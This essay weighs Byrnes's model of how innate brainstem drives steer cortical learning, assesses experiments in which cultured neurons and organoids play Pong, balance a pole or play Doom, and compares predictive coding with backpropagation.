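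Byrnes calls these predictions together a scorecard. The scorecard is needed because the Steering Subsystem has no concept of soup or a fridge, and evolution couldn't wire the subsystem to whichever neurons learn those concepts. But evolution could wire it to a predictor of eating, because the genes determine which predictor has that role.

The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about your body. You are low on energy and about to eat, so it issues positive valence. The thought persists and grows stronger, and the cortex sends the commands that get you out of your chair. If you felt sick, the same scorecard could lead to negative valence, and you would drop the thought and another would replace it.

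As you walk to the kitchen, before anything rewarding has happened, the Steering Subsystem uses the valence assessor's prediction, which is positive and so keeps you walking. When you taste the soup, the signal from your tongue goes to the cortex and, by a separate route, to the brainstem, where innate circuits respond to salt and fat and override the prediction. The assessors adjust upwards if the soup is better than they predicted, or downwards if it has gone off, in which case the same thought will get a lower score tomorrow. The cortex also learns, both from valence and from errors in its predictions of what you will see and taste. It needs no innate teacher to correct those errors, because it can compare each prediction with what you then see and taste.

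People also compare thoughts one after another. You think of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and you keep the better idea. Byrnes argues that the two thoughts can't occur at the same time because they use the same neurons in different patterns. He cites 2007 recordings by Adam Johnson and David Redish of rats at a fork in a maze, in which activity in the hippocampus represented places ahead on one path and then on the other.

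The model is vaguer about long plans. Byrnes proposes that valence rises as a thought gets more "real", from idle daydream to possible plan to decision. His example is wanting to eat a particular Swedish cake again. A reader, Eli Tyre, objected that vividly imagining the cake must activate the idea of eating it more strongly than looking for a cash machine does, even though looking for the machine is a step towards getting the cake. Byrnes replied that some signal in the cortex must distinguish fantasies from workable plans, since people can tell them apart, and that the assessors learn to use it. He then rewrote the passage without specifying the signal, so the model still doesn't fully explain how people get complicated things done.

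### Departures from standard actor-critic learning

The model has the parts of a standard actor-critic system. The Thought Generator combines the actor with a model of the world, and the valence assessor is the critic.

An ordinary critic learns a single number, but Byrnes's model has many other assessors alongside the critic. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. Rats learned that a cue meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they avoided the cue. The experimenters then made the rats crave salt. When the cue next appeared, the rats were drawn to it, although they had never tasted salt in that state. A critic that had stored only "bad" would have needed new experience to change its value. In Byrnes's model, one assessor still predicts something bad while another predicts salt, and the Steering Subsystem overrides the first because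 the body needs salt.

The textbook critic predicts the sum of all future rewards, usually discounted, but the switch in Byrnes's model makes his critic predict roughly the next override. With a single reward at the end of each trial, as in the table above, the two rules give the same values. If a second reward of 1 came some time after the first, the textbook value of A would approach 2 and Byrnes's would approach 1. He prefers his version partly because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem to him afterwards twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. This is weak support, because the brain may just remember pain badly. He also thinks the brain probably doesn't follow either rule exactly.

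Temporal-difference learning also tends to be slow, because value moves back only one step per attempt. At 0.3 seconds per step, a holiday a month away is about 10 million steps ahead. Byrnes answers that an idea such as "I'm getting lunch" stays active from the bus ride to the first bite, so the predictor can connect the two after a single meal. That seems right, but it means the cortex must do much of the looking ahead, and his model doesn't explain how the cortex comes up with such ideas.

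Finally, reward in a standard system usually comes from outside, like the score in a video game. In Byrnes's model it depends partly on what the animal is thinking. For example, a person alone in bed can remember a joke, laugh, and enjoy laughing.

### Many cost functions

Evolution may also have built many different training signals. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that the brain learns by reducing many cost functions, which measure how badly a system is doing. These functions would differ between brain areas and change as the animal grew up. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes them as highly specific and shaped by what each species needs to learn.

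Byrnes gives an example from a 2012 paper by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman. A baby can't be born knowing what every hand looks like, but a simple innate detector could respond when one thing makes another move. Whatever causes the movement is usually a hand, so the detector can train the visual system to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the baby can then use hands to learn where other people are looking.

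Byrnes's model is similar to the 2016 proposal, in which different cost functions train different parts of the cortex. But in Byrnes's model, most of the specialised signals train the assessors, and the cortex learns mainly by predicting its inputs and seeking positive valence. The assessors also explain how an innate signal can respond to something the animal has learned, which a list of cost functions doesn't explain. For example, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The brainstem can't recognise an admired scientist, but an assessor can learn that such moments tend to come with shame.

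In songbirds, learned information can affect reward. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons fire according to how close each note comes to the memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. These findings make a large set of separate training signals plausible, but they don't show that mammals have hundreds of them or that these signals work the way Byrnes thinks.

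### Where friendship and justice come from

Byrnes thinks all human desires ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem. In his example of a hunger striker, he says that hunger and the love of freedom both come from innate drives, and that the stronger one determines what the striker does. People tend to describe only the hunger as an animal urge and to attribute the love of freedom to reason or a better self.

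Here Byrnes disagrees with Hawkins, who otherwise divides the brain in much the same way. Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values. But he also describes "we", meaning that same model, as hoping for a better future while an ignorant old brain holds us back. Byrnes points out that a model without goals couldn't hope for anything. Byrnes is right that Hawkins contradicts himself, although Hawkins could resolve this by accepting that the neocortex has some goals.

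Byrnes supports his view with the example of MuZero, an AI agent that he says would never start fighting for justice if its reward were always zero. This shows that a learner of that kind needs some source of reward, but not that the desire for justice comes from a social drive. A child could come to value fairness because fair dealing brings food and comfort. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1930s that a motive can also outlive the need that started it, as when a retired sailor still longs for the sea. Byrnes's model allows for this, since an assessor in defer-to-predictor mode can keep its old value until something corrects it. So his claim is about where a desire began, and the desire can outlast the original drive.

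His evidence from rodents is more direct. Marblestone mentions work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase socialising when mice are reunited. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another set of hypothalamic neurons that helps control mating. Byrnes fully expects people to have similar circuits. But a circuit that makes a lonely mouse seek company falls far short of explaining a sense of justice, and the hypothalamus could be necessary for social behaviour without being its only source. In people, damage to the lower part of the frontal cortex can also blunt guilt and concern for others. Byrnes can reply that this damage removes the thoughts that would have triggered the innate reactions, so such cases are consistent with his model but aren't evidence for it.

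Byrnes also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that nobody can derive a conclusion about what ought to be from facts alone. He argues that because the cortex learns facts by predicting what it will sense, its sense of "ought" must come from somewhere else. He acknowledges that some philosophers reject the law. A bigger problem is that the law is about logical inference, and brains don't have to acquire their wants that way. A change in an animal's wiring could make it want something without any reasoning.

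Byrnes makes a stronger argument when he asks why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. We can ask "why?" again of any reason the striker gives, and the answers have to stop at something that just feels good or bad. This makes it hard to believe that reason alone supplies motives. It doesn't show that the feeling is innate, since it could have been learned in childhood.

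Byrnes says he has known high-functioning sociopaths who could answer questions about ethics correctly but weren't moved by ethics. If he has described them accurately, understanding justice is different from caring about it. Their indifference could come from their innate drives, but it could also come from their upbringing. Byrnes hasn't identified the drive behind a hunger strike. He suspects that it is partly pride, because making a long-term commitment involves imagining how one would look to other people, and he has since proposed more specific social rewards, such as sympathy. He doesn't expect each drive to correspond to an English word, and he agrees with the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett that named emotions such as sadness don't each have a matching innate circuit.

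### How much of this is known?

Neuroscientists broadly agree that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for hunger, temperature and many reflexes, that some of these circuits influence social behaviour in rodents, and that many dopamine neurons respond to errors in predicting reward. Byrnes combines these facts in his own way, which includes the sharp line between learning and steering, the switch between two modes, and his theory that the cerebellum holds about 300,000 short-term predictors, which send signals early to make up for delays in the nervous system.

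Byrnes says these are his own beliefs, not a consensus. Much of the work is in blog posts, and a version of the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* is available as a preprint. He has worked through the long-term predictor in his head but hasn't simulated it, which would be a fairly easy way to find mistakes. He has also changed the anatomy a lot. In 2024 he wrote that he had been confused about many things two years earlier, and he dropped one piece of evidence about dopamine after the Princeton neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw corrected him. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects.

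Some circumstantial evidence supports the Thought Assessors. Byrnes cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues, in which two groups of amygdala cells with different embryonic origins responded in different circumstances and connected to different targets. A 2020 paper by Verharen and colleagues discusses dopamine neurons that fire when something bad happens. This would be strange for a pure reward signal, but it makes sense if the neurons train a predictor of freezing or stress hormones. Byrnes expects such predictors in four of the five regions these neurons seem to train. The dopamine signal may also differ between parts of the striatum. In *Reward-Induced Phasic Dopamine Release in the Monkey Ventral Striatum and Putamen* (2015), a missing reward consistently lowered dopamine in the ventral striatum but sometimes raised it in the putamen, although the study used only two monkeys and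 a preliminary method. All of this evidence also fits other theories with several dopamine signals.

A sharper test would use one of the small groups of amygdala cells that Byrnes thinks genes assign to a particular bodily reaction, such as a group that seems to predict cortisol release. An experimenter could play a neutral tone to a mouse and, a moment later, activate the dopamine neurons that supervise that group. After enough repetitions, the tone alone should release cortisol without making the mouse seek out the tone or salivate. Silencing the group should then remove this learned response but leave the innate response to real danger intact. If the tone became generally attractive instead, or if silencing the cells removed both responses, Byrnes would be wrong about that group. Similar failures in one group after another would refute most of his account of the Thought Assessors.

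Byrnes's rule for calculating value could be tested by giving animals juice after different cues. One cue would lead to a single drop, and another to the same drop followed several seconds later by a second. If value is the sum of future rewards, dopamine neurons should respond more strongly to the cue for two drops. If value is only the next override, they should respond about equally to both cues. The result might not refute his rule, because he allows that the brain may use something between the two and says that either rule can imitate the other if the reward itself depends on what the animal expects.

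## Could neurons grown in a dish become generally intelligent?

Nothing researchers have grown so far is close to being generally intelligent. In the best experiments, cultured neurons got somewhat better at a simple game within minutes, but the improvement didn't reliably last until the next session. The idea attracts investment partly because living neurons learn without anyone programming them.

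### Flat cultures and organoids

Cortical Labs grows neurons in a flat layer on a chip. It used a laboratory system called DishBrain for its first experiments and now sells a computer called the CL1. A three-dimensional organoid partly organises itself, so it resembles early brain tissue more closely than a flat layer does. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* credits Thomas Hartung's team with the term "organoid intelligence", and Lena Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues set out a research programme under that name in 2023. They want to compute with human brain organoids connected to computers. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs prefers the term "bioengineered intelligence" for his own aim of building small neural circuits to a design instead of relying on tissue to organise itself.

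Both groups use the same kind of loop. The tissue sits on a grid of electrodes. An electrode detects the small voltage change when a nearby neuron spikes, and it can deliver a pulse that makes nearby neurons spike. Software converts the state of a game into pulses, counts the spikes that follow, turns the counts into a move and updates the game. It may also send an extra signal as feedback. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* traces this approach to Steve Potter, whose cultures controlled a simulated animal, and describes a later experiment in which cultures kept a simulated aircraft steady.

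Half of the loop is software, so a rising score doesn't show that the neurons have learned. The software may have learned to make better use of unchanged neurons.

### Pong

In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected cortical cells from mouse embryos and from human stem cells to a simplified version of Pong. Most of their chips held about 800,000 to a million cells. Eight electrodes supplied the position of the ball. Spikes in one region of the chip moved the paddle up, and spikes in another moved it down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same burst at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

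The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. They ran 239 sessions with 20 cultures, plus 160 control sessions. The controls used chips without cells, living cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the game, or random numbers in place of a culture. Only the cultures that received the game signals improved, and in the last 15 minutes they had longer rallies than every control group. But the standard of play was low, since any rally of more than three hits counted as long. The human cultures also began worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement only closed that gap.

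DishBrain had no trained program to interpret the spikes, and the regions for moving the paddle were fixed, so the change in play probably came from the cells. It is less clear that the cells were learning from their results. In a second experiment of 486 sessions, some cultures got the usual feedback, others got silence after a miss, and the rest got no feedback, with missed balls bouncing back into play. Only the first group improved significantly. This shows that the feedback mattered, but not that its timing did, because no group received the same bursts and noise at moments unrelated to its play. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation decoupled from the game among the experiments still to do.

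That control is important because even a material without cells can seem to learn. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, cites a study in which a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer, got better at Pong when researchers connected it to the game in a similar way. Electrical stimulation can leave lasting changes in many materials, and some of those changes will happen to improve play.

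The cultures also didn't reliably retain what they had learned, and seemed to start again each session. Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement between sessions over several days, which they say is to be expected because cortical cells don't specialise in long-term memory. That may be true of a small culture, but most neuroscientists think the cortex stores many long-term memories after the hippocampus has helped to form them.

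### Why would noise teach anything?

A dish has none of the innate drives in Byrnes's model, so the researchers couldn't reward it with food or company. They took their feedback from the free energy principle, a theory developed by Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors. It holds that any system that stays separate from its surroundings acts as though it were reducing a quantity called variational free energy:

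F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)]

Here o is the sensory input, and p(o) is its probability under the system's model of the world. The first term, −ln p(o), is called surprise. An input that the model treats as certain has a surprise of 0, while one of eight equally likely inputs has a surprise of ln 8 ≈ 2.1. The second term measures the gap between q(s), the system's current guess about the hidden causes s of its input, and the best guess it could make. This gap is never negative, so F is at least as large as the surprise.

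A system can reduce F by improving its guess or by acting so that its input becomes more predictable. In DishBrain, hitting the ball leads to a predictable burst and missing it leads to noise. If the theory is right, the culture should therefore change its activity in ways that produce more hits. (Predictive coding, a method for training artificial networks, also works by reducing errors in prediction.)

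As a test, the researchers measured the entropy of the cultures' firing, a rough measure of how varied it was. Entropy rose after the noise, as they had predicted, but this is weak support because noisy input tends to make any responsive network's output noisier. After adjusting for the number of spikes, they found that silence after a miss raised entropy even more than noise did, yet the cultures given silence didn't improve significantly. Kagan and colleagues reply that what matters is how unpredictable the input will be, and that silence is less disruptive than noise. They call the results supportive but not conclusive.

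Their paper also gives a simpler explanation. The regular burst after a hit may stabilise the culture's current connections, while the noise after a miss disrupts them. The culture would then drift through different patterns of connection and spend longer in those that produce hits. This would be a crude form of trial and error that doesn't require the cells to have any model of the game.

### Organoids as reservoirs

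In Brainoware, a system that Cai and colleagues introduced in 2023, most of the deliberate training took place outside the tissue. The system used a method called reservoir computing:

x(t) = F(x(t − 1), u(t))

y(t) = W·x(t)

The input u is a pattern of electrical pulses that represents, for example, a snippet of speech. The organoid responds with a pattern of activity, x, which depends on the input and on its own activity just before. A conventional program then adjusts the weights W until the output y is correct. The organoid helps by turning similar sounds into activity that is easier to tell apart.

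Cai and colleagues asked the system to identify which of eight people was speaking a vowel, and it reached about 78% accuracy. They also reported that the organoid's own connections changed as it received the training clips, so some learning may have happened there. But the system could score well even if the organoid learned nothing. In 2003 two researchers in Britain used ripples in a bucket of water as the reservoir and trained a simple program to distinguish the spoken words "zero" and "one", although the water itself did not learn.

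### Balancing a pole

Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave mouse organoids a harder control problem. In this standard test, called cart-pole, a controller moves a virtual cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. Two neurons received the pole's angle as pulses of varying frequency, and the spikes of two others determined the force on the cart. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees.

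The software sent the training signal to a separate set of neurons, and only between attempts. If the average of the last five attempts was worse than that of the last 20, it delivered a brief train of pulses. In the "adaptive" condition, a reinforcement learning program chose which pair of neurons to stimulate, based on which pairs had led to improvement before. In the "random" condition, the software stimulated five neurons at random, and in the "null" condition it stimulated none.

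The researchers tested 16 organoids for more than 125 hours, in cycles that typically lasted 15 minutes. A cycle counted as proficient if its 90th-percentile attempt lasted at least about 20 seconds, a threshold they took from the best 1% of a random controller's results. A cycle could therefore count as proficient even if the organoid dropped the pole sooner in most attempts.

| Training | Cycles | Proficient |
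|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive only | 141 | 45.4% |

The study appeared in *Cell Reports* in 2026. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, says that training raised the success rate from 4.5% to 46%, but the 46% figure comes from separate experiments that used adaptive training throughout. The fairer comparison is between 4.4% and 22.8%, which is still a large difference. Some of the benefit could have come from stimulating fewer cells, though, because the random signal went to five neurons and the adaptive signal went to two.

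Here both the tissue and the software changed. The rules for converting spikes into forces stayed fixed during each experiment, so the software couldn't take over the balancing. But it learned which stimulation worked, and people had already picked the input and output neurons by hand. If an organoid never kept the pole up for ten seconds in its first cycle, they picked different neurons. UC Santa Cruz quotes Keith Hengen, a biologist who wasn't involved, as saying that the capacity for adaptive computation is "intrinsic to cortical tissue itself". The experiment supports the weaker claim that a program can push cortical tissue into states that balance a pole. Performance returned to its starting level after 45 minutes of rest.

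### Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of a CL1 playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. The programmer Sean Cole had connected the game to the cells in about a week, according to Harper's *A Petri Dish Of Human Brain Neurons*. The system uses far more software than DishBrain. An artificial neural network, the encoder, converts what is happening in the game into pulses for the cells. A second program, the decoder, turns the cells' spike counts into moves such as turning or shooting. Both programs learn through a standard reinforcement learning method.

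Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, suggests that the cells may be just "riding along" while the software learns to play. He quotes a warning in Cole's notes that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it starts choosing the moves itself. But in Cole's *doom-neuron*, the warning is about an optional, more complex decoder, and Cole adds that random data from the development kit might have caused the problem. The decoder in the video was linear, so it could only add up weighted spike counts.

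Cole thinks the cells do the learning. When he replaced their spikes with random numbers or zeros, the system didn't improve at all. Buntz writes that the game still plays under those conditions, which could also be true, since a character can move around without getting better. But Cole's test shows only that the decoder needs useful spikes. Even if the cells never changed, the encoder could learn which pulses produce which spikes, as long as the cells responded to each pattern of pulses fairly consistently. Replacing the spikes with noise would then still ruin the system's play.

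Cole also froze the encoder and reports that the reward still rose. This is better evidence, but he gives no figures, and the decoder can keep learning unless someone freezes it too. A convincing test would freeze both the encoder and the decoder, then compare real feedback with feedback at random times. Until someone publishes such a test, the Doom demonstration is poor evidence that the CL1's neurons have learned Doom, though it is good evidence that the device is easy to program. The company makes modest claims about the neurons' skill, and its scientist Alon Loeffler says in the video that they play "a lot like a beginner".

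### From a dish to AGI

The only general intelligence we know of runs on neurons, which can learn from little data and use little energy. The argument for going further is that if laboratories can grow and connect enough neurons, the result might be generally intelligent. Kagan and colleagues suggest that a general form of biological intelligence could even arrive before AGI on silicon.

Human intelligence shows that neurons can produce general intelligence when they are arranged as a human brain and develop in a human body. It doesn't show that a large enough number of neurons would do so in another arrangement. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum, but it doesn't have human-level general intelligence.

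The evidence on learning speed is also thin. PerfScience's *Inside the Cortical Labs CL1* reports that DishBrain learned Pong in about five minutes, while a standard deep reinforcement learning program would take around 90. But after five minutes, DishBrain's cultures were only playing better than chance. They also received the ball's position directly, whereas many game-playing programs have to find it in an image. Someone who already knew the aim of the game could write a one-line rule, "move towards the ball", that would play much better with no training.

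Scaling faces several separate problems. The most obvious is the number of cells. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million neurons for a rack of 20 CL1s that started up in Singapore in August, or 800,000 each. Matching the human brain's 86 billion would take

86,000,000,000 / 800,000 = 107,500 units

At the bulk price of $20,000 that PerfScience reports, the machines would cost about $2.2 billion. The company says a CL1 can keep its neurons alive for up to six months, so the owner would have to replace all the cells at least twice a year. Some accounts of the Doom demonstration say each chip held 200,000 neurons, which would quadruple the number of machines needed.

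These neurons would also not form one brain, because separate CL1 units can communicate only through their electrodes. Each unit has 59, or one for every 13,600 cells. A single human retina sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Research chips have more electrodes, but those at Santa Cruz could stimulate through at most 32 at a time, and they touched only one side of the organoid. More electrodes would help, but a flat chip can't reach the middle of thick tissue.

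Thick tissue also needs a blood supply. Oxygen diffuses only a fraction of a millimetre through dense living tissue, so the cells in the middle of a large organoid tend to die. In *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, Hartung and colleagues describe tiny channels that could carry nutrients in place of blood vessels. If these work well, organoids could grow beyond their present size, which UC Santa Cruz compares to a peppercorn. Supplying thick tissue looks like a difficult engineering problem, but it has a solution, since blood vessels keep whole brains alive.

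The tissue's short life may be a more fundamental obstacle. A child takes years to learn to talk and reason, and a culture that dies after six months wouldn't have time. Nobody can copy what a culture has learned into a new one, as a developer copies the weights of a trained network, because nobody can read the strengths of all its synapses and reproduce them in other cells. Each replacement would have to learn everything again. Longer-lived tissue would reduce this problem, but nobody could quickly make many copies of a skilled culture.

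Finally, today's tissue lacks most of the brain's parts. The Santa Cruz organoids have no dopamine system, and neither they nor the CL1 has a hippocampus or hypothalamus. David Haussler, a leader of the Santa Cruz work, thinks lasting improvement will probably require organoids with several of the brain regions involved in learning. Researchers can already grow and fuse different kinds of organoid. But if builders have to supply the right regions, connect them properly and provide suitable drives, they will need much of the theory that using living neurons was supposed to make unnecessary.

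### How much power does a dish use?

Cortical Labs presents its machines as an answer to the energy demands of AI. Its chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, says a CL1 uses less energy than a handheld calculator, according to TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*. Yet the company's own figure for a unit is about 25 watts, as Stan (2026) reports in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*. A whole human brain runs on about 20. Per neuron, this comes to

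CL1: 25 W / 800,000 ≈ 31 microwatts

Brain: 20 W / 86,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00023 microwatts

The CL1 therefore uses about 134,000 times as much power per neuron. Nearly all of that power must go to the pumps, heating and electronics. The cells would need only about 0.2 milliwatts at the brain's rate, so the comparison with a calculator could be true only of the cells. Larger cultures could share the same life support, which would reduce the power per neuron. But 107,500 of today's units would draw about 2.7 megawatts, not counting any computers that run the encoder, the decoder and the game.

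Power use also means little without a measure of the work done. IO+ notes that the company has published no benchmarks for the Singapore rack, so nobody can compare its energy use with that of an ordinary chip on the same task. A microcontroller that costs a few dollars can play Pong perfectly on a fraction of a watt. Cortical Labs and its partner DayOne plan to install 120 units in Melbourne and up to 1,000 in Singapore, according to TechSpot. Even the larger site would have less than 1% of the neurons in one human brain. It could be valuable for drug testing and for studying how neurons learn, which are easier to justify than replacing data centres. Haussler says his own group aims to advance brain research and medicine, not to replace computers with lab-grown tissue.

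### Sentience, welfare and consent

The most heated dispute over DishBrain was about the word "sentience" in its paper's title. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The word ordinarily means the ability to feel, which the experiment didn't test. In 2023, a group of neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı objected in the same journal that the evidence didn't justify claims of intelligence and sentience. Kagan's team defended its definition and called for the field to agree on its terms. The critics have the better argument, because a learning thermostat might also meet the definition, and most readers would have taken the title to claim much more than that.

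Nobody has good evidence that present cultures feel anything. The hydrogel also improved at Pong, so a culture's tendency to avoid noise isn't a sign of distress. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* describes the Santa Cruz organoids as too simple for anything like thought or sentience. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* takes the question more seriously, and points out that organoids can produce electrical activity similar to the brain waves doctors record from the scalp. But people also produce brain waves under general anaesthesia, so we can't tell from the waves alone whether tissue is conscious.

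The risk of suffering would grow with the tissue, and some of the changes most likely to make it more capable are also the most worrying. An organoid with a working reward system might learn far better than a sheet of cortex, but it would also have circuits associated with pleasure and suffering in animals. Since it couldn't cry out or pull away, researchers would need another way to detect suffering, and no accepted test exists. In November 2025 the Santa Cruz group announced $1.9 million from the US National Science Foundation for work that includes benchmarks of organoid intelligence and monitoring for signs of consciousness. Stanford law professor Hank Greely asks in UC Santa Cruz's *Effort aims to uncover the learning and reasoning potential of brain organoids* whether the law should treat such organoids as tissue samples, laboratory animals, persons or something else.

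Consent is a more immediate problem. The CL1's neurons come from skin or blood donated by adult volunteers, according to Harper. DishBrain's human stem cells came from the foreskins of newborns, who couldn't consent. Donors often consent to medical research in broad terms, without knowing which experiments will follow. Someone who agreed to disease research might object to a company growing their cells into neurons and renting them out to play video games. Asking donors specifically about learning experiments and commercial computing would be simple now, but it gets harder once a cell line has spread to many laboratories.

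## How do brain-based methods relate to deep learning?

Some of deep learning's basic designs came from neuroscience, and neuroscientists have used its mathematics to study the brain. The main difference is in training. Nearly every large network learns by backpropagation, which a brain probably can't run in its usual form, so some researchers are looking for a learning rule that neurons could use. Others build whole systems around ideas about the brain and report that these systems learn faster or reason better.

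### What each field took from the other

In experiments on cats that began in the late 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel found two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to an edge at one angle in one small part of the view. A complex cell responds to the same angle anywhere in a somewhat larger area, and they proposed that it does so by collecting signals from many simple cells. In 1980 the Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a network with alternating layers of the two types. Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation in 1989 to train a related network to read handwritten postcodes. Engineers call such networks convolutional. Each convolutional layer computes

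y(i, j) = f(Σ w(a, b) × x(i + a, j + b) + c), summed over a and b

Here x is the image, y(i, j) is the response at one position, c is an adjustable constant, and w is a small filter, often with 3 × 3 weights. The layer applies the same weights at every position, so an edge detector learned in one corner of the picture works everywhere. Many networks then keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, which makes them less sensitive to exact position, much like a complex cell. Engineers kept the layout that Hubel and Wiesel had found but added weight sharing as a shortcut, which the cortex can't use because each neuron has its own synapses.

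Neuroscientists have also used an idea from machine learning, temporal-difference learning, to interpret dopamine signals. Sutton and Barto had worked out its error formula years before Schultz and colleagues found a matching pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons.

Some programs drew on both neuroscience and deep learning. DeepMind's 2013 program for Atari games learned from errors in predicted reward. It also stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them, which Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, compares to the hippocampus replaying past experience. He thinks the program perhaps marked the high point of optimism about brain-inspired AI.

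### Which connections should change?

When a network makes a mistake, it has to work out which of its connections to change and by how much. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through a connection of strength 0.5 to a middle neuron, then through a connection of strength 2 to an output neuron. The output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1, but the right answer is 1.5, so the error is 0.5. Backpropagation gives

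change in second connection ∝ error × middle activity = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

change in first connection ∝ error × second connection × input = 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1

The first connection gets the larger change because the second one doubles its effect on the output. A computer can look up the second connection's strength, but a synapse has no known way to measure the strength of another synapse further along. The problem is harder in a deep network, where the correct change to each weight depends on all the weights between it and the output. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) gives this as the reason many researchers think the brain can't use backpropagation.

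To run backpropagation, a brain could send errors back along separate fibres, but these would need the same strengths as the forward connections. It would also have to remember what each neuron was doing when the signal first passed through, and to represent both positive and negative errors. But Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that backward connections with fixed random strengths can train small networks, because the forward connections gradually adapt to them. A brain may therefore need only a rough version of backpropagation, though this may not work well in a large network.

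### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is one of the best-developed alternatives. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and every neuron has an error that measures how far its activity is from the prediction. In the version that Innocenti and colleagues use, leaving out some scaling factors, the errors and their total are

ε(k) = z(k) − W(k) φ(z(k−1))

E = ½ × Σ ‖ε(k)‖², summed over the layers

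Here z(k) is the activity of layer k, W(k) holds the weights leading into it, and φ is a fixed function. When an input arrives, the network first lets every layer take its predicted value, so all the errors are zero. During training, the program then sets the output to the right answer, which creates an error there. The layers in between adjust their activity to reduce E:

change in z(k) ∝ −ε(k) + φ′(z(k)) × W(k+1)ᵀ ε(k+1)

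The first term pulls a neuron towards its own prediction, while the second pulls it towards a value that would make its prediction of the next layer more accurate. The symbol ᵀ means that the program uses the weights in reverse. Once the activity has settled, each connection changes according to the activity at one end and the error at the other:

change in W(k) ∝ ε(k) × φ(z(k−1))

In the two-connection example, fixing the output at 1.5 moves the middle neuron's activity from 0.5 to 0.7. Its error is then 0.2, and the output's error is 1.5 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.1. Both connections get stronger, as they should, but in different proportions than backpropagation would produce.

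| Method | Change in first connection | Change in second connection |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 0.25 |
| Predictive coding, output fixed at the answer | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Predictive coding, output nudged with strength 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

The last row uses equilibrium propagation, which pulls the output slightly towards the answer and divides the resulting changes by the strength of the pull. As the pull gets weaker, these changes converge to those of backpropagation. When the pull is very weak, however, the errors become so small that a computer's rounding can erase them before they reach the early layers. Noise in a real neuron would presumably erase them even at a much stronger pull.

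Innocenti and colleagues proved that predictive coding also gives the same gradients as backpropagation in simplified networks without the function φ, if the layers are much wider than the network is deep. In their tests, this held at the start of training when the width was about 32 times the depth, but the gradients diverged as training went on.

The weight rule is local, but the activity rule still uses W(k+1) in reverse, so the backward connections have to match the forward ones. This is less of a problem than in ordinary backpropagation because the forward and backward connections join the same two groups of neurons, so the same local rule could change both equally. If all connections also slowly weakened, any initial difference between them would fade. It is unknown whether real synapses do this.

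In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 theory of the visual cortex, higher areas predict the activity of lower ones. In most of the networks that engineers train to label pictures, predictions run the other way, from the picture towards the label. Their success is therefore much weaker evidence that the cortex uses the learning rule than that the rule works.

### How well does it scale?

Deep predictive coding networks have been hard to train because the error tends to stay near the output, so the early layers have almost nothing to learn from. Innocenti and colleagues rescaled the layers to keep their activity stable and trained networks of up to 128 layers. These reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 89% on small pictures of clothing, both very easy tests by current standards. The thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) still described training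 very deep networks on large datasets such as ImageNet as the main challenge for local learning.

*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reported the first predictive coding network trained on the full ImageNet set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network had ten layers, and the right label was missing from its top five guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. The predictive coding network's error rate was also lower than the 15.3% of AlexNet, the 2012 network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning.

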